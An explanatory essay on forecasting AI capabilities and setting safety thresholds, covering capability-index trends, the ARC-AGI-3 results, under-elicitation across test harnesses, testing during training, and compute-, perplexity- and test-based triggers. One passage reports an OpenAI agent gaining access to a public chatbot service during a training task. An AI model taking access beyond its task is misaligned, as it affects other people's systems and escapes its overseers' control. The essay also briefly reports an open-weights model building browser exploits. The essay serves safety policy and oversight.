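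Researchers could also look for the shared mechanism directly by disabling function vector heads, which few-shot accuracy depends on. If an instruction triggers the same ability as a set of examples, disabling these heads should also sharply reduce a tuned model's accuracy without examples. If that accuracy barely fell, it would be strong evidence that the tuned model uses a different mechanism, even if its scores correlated perfectly with the base model's.

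## What this means for capability forecasts and safety thresholds

A forecast of AI capabilities can cover any of four things about a planned model: its average loss, its place on an index that combines many tests, its score on one known test, or its untested abilities. Forecasters do best on average loss and worst on untested abilities. Safety rules depend on these forecasts to different degrees, and a rule that relies on one can't take effect earlier or be more precise than the forecast allows.

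### Average loss and combined indexes

Developers can forecast average loss fairly well because they choose model size and data before training starts, but these forecasts work only for pretraining and only over modest gaps in compute.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Epoch fitted that line to 13 record-setting models, the last from June 2026. For each week to the end of the year, it also gave a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90 percent of the time.

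Two later records, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November, provide a test.

| Model | Release | Score on the line | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 |

Astra fell inside the range. Fable 5.2 landed on the upper edge, about six points above the line, or roughly five months ahead of schedule. Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point". Epoch also changed its scoring method before publishing these scores, which moved the stronger models by about one point on average, enough to put Fable 5.2 on either side of the edge.

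The index may become harder to interpret as models reach the top of its tests. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the revised scores depend on how Epoch treats perfect results. In any index that converts test scores to ability with an S-shaped curve, a perfect score implies infinite ability, so someone has to replace 100 percent with a lower number. In log-odds, 99 percent is 4.6 and 99.9 percent is 6.9, so an arbitrary choice between them matters.

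Even so, both forecasts were roughly right over five months, which is better than forecasts of most single tests can do. A combined index is easier to predict because surprises on separate tests partly cancel out, just as averaging makes loss easier to predict. The surprises don't cancel when one change raises scores on many tests at once. Before reasoning models, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to December 2024 gives a record of about 134, with 139 at the top of the range, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 142.7. By June 2026 the same trend would have reached about 144, while the actual record was 162.

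In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for this break in several measures of ability, including a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The break came with a new way of training models, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the old trend. A forecast of the index is therefore conditional on training methods continuing to improve at their recent pace.

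### One test, and the abilities nobody has tested

The index was close to its line in September 2026, but one well-known test had changed beyond recognition in six months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, calibrated the games on members of the public, who can solve all of them. Its paper on the benchmark gives the best AI score at the release in March as 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July it measured 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.)

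| Model | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 62.7 |

In March, even a forecaster who knew that the index would rise by 14 points between the first and last of these models could not have converted that rise into an ARC-AGI-3 score. Every score up to then was close to zero, so the S-shaped curve could have started to rise steeply within months or within years. Forecasting was much easier after July, because one model had left the flat part of the curve.

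This is not good evidence of a new case of emergence from scale. The two companies that made the models have not published the models' sizes, and the models differ in training data, reinforcement learning and how much reasoning they do before each move. The series of best scores also uses whichever model is strongest on the test, so it doesn't follow one design as it grows. ARC Prize's description of Astra as a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities" fits the results but doesn't explain what caused them.

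The people who built the test were also surprised. Before the launch, they expected that even when AI systems solved a game, they would need many more moves than a person. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

Expert forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median specialist expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveys is still substantially underestimating progress.

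Past forecasting errors are a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its centre by a set amount. In the contests that CSET describes, researchers' forecasts were far too low in 2021 but much closer a year later, so adding a fixed amount to the second set would have made it worse.

Forecasters have no curve to extend for abilities that nobody has tested. They can at best think of abilities that might matter, write tests for them and treat each as a known test whose scores start flat. Any ability they miss will surprise them, even if it improved smoothly for years. A good test score may also be weak evidence about harm. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The model did not seem to help. No one has an obvious smooth measure that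 would have predicted the scale at which a later model would change that result.

### The argument for testing during training

If forecasts can miss dangerous abilities, developers have a reason to test models while they are still training them. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A dangerous ability could be too weak to detect in one model and serious in the next.
2. Forecasts from earlier models may give no warning of it.
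3. A model can do harm before its developer releases it.
4. Tests on snapshots would find the ability early enough to stop the run or add safeguards.

Therefore developers should test at intervals during training, not only before release.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect. GPT-3's addition and the Pythia models' copying ability both went from almost nothing to competence between neighbouring sizes, but neither ability is dangerous, and the sizes were far apart. Steps between leading models have usually been smaller, which leaves less room for surprises. The seven models that set successive records on Epoch's index after GPT-5, up to June 2026, each beat the previous record by at most 3.2 points. But the latest steps have been larger. Astra scored about 6.5 points above the June record, and Fable 5.2 scored five points above Astra.

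The second premise holds for now. The best evidence that anyone can forecast an ability from models that lack it covers four benchmarks, and those forecasts extend only to models trained with two to four times as much compute. Better methods could narrow the premise to abilities that forecasters hadn't thought of.

A recent incident supports the third. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws partly on TechCrunch, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. A model that uses tools during training can affect other people's systems before any release decision. This risk comes from how developers train models, so it would matter even if every ability grew smoothly.

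The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the developer tests every ten. An ability that forms quickly could go undetected for up to ten days, plus the time the test takes. Thorough tests take a long time. CSET notes that almost a year passed between the release of GPT-4 and the completion of the RAND trials. With progress at 14 index points a year, the model tested in such a slow study is well behind the current one by the time the study ends. Tests during training therefore have to be short and automatic, which limits them to what a program can check.

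Testing a snapshot also misses abilities that later training adds. In Qu's experiments, reinforcement learning raised a success rate from perhaps one in 21,000 to almost one in two, so a test before that training would have found nothing. Testing again after each stage reduces this problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a rule, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. These reviews detect what changed between stages, but they come too late if a new ability appears and causes trouble within a stage.

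The argument supports testing models during training, but a developer who can't be sure of finding an ability in time also needs safeguards that work when the tests miss it.

### Does gradual growth give enough warning?

Niu and colleagues take a more reassuring view, because translation improved gradually in the Pythia models and tests could detect even copying early in training. If Lu and colleagues are also right that most supposedly emergent abilities depend on in-context learning, giving a model good examples of a task should usually show whether it can do the task. Testers would also have less reason to worry about hidden abilities of an entirely different kind.

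CSET reports that the US House Science Committee described the idea of emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", referring to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper on scoring. That claim goes well beyond the paper, because the researchers chose their smoother scores only after the jumps in performance were known.

Even if an ability grows gradually, someone has to decide what level is too high. In November 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.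 Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, the company's second threshold for biological risk.

The blogger agrees with that decision but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what number would have changed it. If 15 days is acceptable, is 30? Each model is only moderately better than the one before, so there is never an obvious moment to act, whereas a sudden new ability would force a decision. This is a serious problem for the reassuring view, because smooth progress gives warning only to people who set a threshold beforehand.

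The same post also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger a threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, though the blogger considers the two reasonably close in ability. Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, even though measurements existed and the growth wasn't sudden.

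### When the test is too weak

A test measures a model together with the prompt, the tools and the effort the tester allows. If these are poor, the score understates what the model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. This can make a capability seem flat at first when it is already improving, and can lead safety testers to think a model is safer than it is.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest recent example. ARC Prize ran the same model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. The table gives the scores in percent at each level of reasoning effort.

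| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

One model can score 17.5 or 99.9 percent on the same games, depending on the setup. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness but almost none on the other harness, where the model could build on its earlier thinking. The model also did worse with low effort than with none. The best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run, so a tester can't assume that spending more money will reveal a model's limits.

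ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the Standard harness for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same conditions. A safety tester wants to know the most a model could do for someone who has worked out how to use it, so the higher score is the relevant one.

The gap can also open after testing. CSET's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. Researchers discovered that it greatly improved the mathematical ability of existing models with no further training. Anyone who had tested those models beforehand would have underestimated their ability without any way to know it.

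Fine-tuning is a stronger form of elicitation than prompting, and in Snell and colleagues' tests it revealed abilities in models whose few-shot scores were still flat. Results also depend on which copy of the model the tester uses, because developers often store parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Berti and colleagues summarise experiments in which LLaMA models kept most of their abilities with 4 bits per parameter but fell to near chance with 2 bits, and recovered some of the loss after fine-tuning. A test of the 2-bit copy would have missed abilities that the full model had.

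A model's failure in testing is reassuring only if the tester has made many more attempts than any likely attacker would, with methods at least as good. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 3 percent. But if the rate is 3 percent, someone else who makes 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

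In a recent experiment, Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch report that GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not get the same result against Chrome, but they noted that better prompting or a stronger model could change that. Once a model's parameters are public, other people can keep trying indefinitely.

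### Rules that depend on compute, loss or test results

A safety rule needs a condition that brings extra duties into force, and the EU AI Act uses training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 took. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds.

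The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training starts, without forecasting anything. It also doesn't depend on how well the model is prompted. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse as training methods improve. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters scored 142.4 in April 2026. That is about the same as o1, the best model sixteen months earlier, and 35 points more than a Meta model of similar size from 2023. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, Google would have had to train Gemma 4 on about 54 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, so a model that matches an earlier leader may still fall below it.

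More and more models will exceed a fixed compute threshold. The computing capacity that companies add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The threshold will therefore cover a growing share of models that aren't near the frontier, while missing small, efficient ones. Compute works best as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

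OpenAI has proposed a different trigger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels, which OpenAI would define by perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and other evaluations. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work, which OpenAI says becomes harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

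Perplexity is attractive as a safety threshold because scaling laws predict it. A developer could estimate before a training run whether the finished model would cross the threshold, and plan safeguards in time. There is also some evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, whatever their size. Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in architecture and training settings.

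A safety threshold based on perplexity has the same weaknesses as other measures of average loss, which can hide a rare but dangerous ability and don't show how a model will respond to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains are behind much of the recent progress. A developer could stay within the limit and keep adding ability in later training.

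He also accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500 nats. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 2.0 nats per token and its perplexity is 7.4. The other divides it into 200 tokens, which gives 2.5 nats per token and a perplexity of 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's published perplexity figures were measured on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. For these reasons, the proposal would have to rely mainly on its "other evaluations".

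Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing frameworks use tested ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, "with the right tools and access", it can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. That wording makes elicitation part of the rule, because a failure without the right tools doesn't count as evidence of safety.

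A trigger of this kind is tied directly to the dangerous ability, so it works the same way whether the ability came from scale, data or a new training method. The drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so without a forecast, developers have to prepare safeguards before they know whether they are necessary. OpenAI had some notice in Astra's case, since it had announced earlier that the model might reach the Critical level and then ran more evaluations.

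The companies that run the tests also set the thresholds and can change them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. A threshold that a company changes while a model is approaching it can't serve as an advance commitment, even though the revision may well improve the framework, especially after an incident has exposed gaps in it.

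A sensible rule would use compute or forecast loss to decide, before runs start, which ones need testing and how often, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards apply. The threshold should be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for possible capability growth between tests and for capabilities the tests fail to elicit. Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the allowance for elicitation may need to be larger than the allowance for growth.

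### What a usable forecast contains

"The next model may be able to hack browsers" is not a forecast that anyone can check. A usable version would read something like this:

> Our next model has a 30 percent chance of building working attacks on at least 5 of 20 unfamiliar browser flaws, given 100 attempts at each. This forecast assumes two to four times the compute of our current model and the same training data and methods. Testers will first fine-tune the model on 500 solved examples and give it tools for running code.

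A forecast's metric has to include the number of attempts, since a model that rarely succeeds in one attempt may often succeed at least once in 100. The forecast also has to specify the elicitation method, because a different harness or a fine-tuned copy can turn a failure into a success. It has to state the range of scale it covers, or a forecaster could claim credit for an ability that arrived three models later. If the developer changes the training method, the forecast no longer applies and the forecaster needs a new one. A forecast that extended the old index line at the end of 2024 would have failed for this reason.

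Forecasters who state probabilities can be scored. Under the Brier score, a 30 percent forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but if someone gives a 30 percent chance to each of thirty events, about nine should happen. The record would soon show if a forecaster was too low as consistently as the experts of 2022 were.

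The developer can also act on a probability well below one half. Precautions cost money. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August, for example, has a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. Suppose that extra safeguards for one model cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the ability appeared. They would be worth the cost at any probability above 5 percent.
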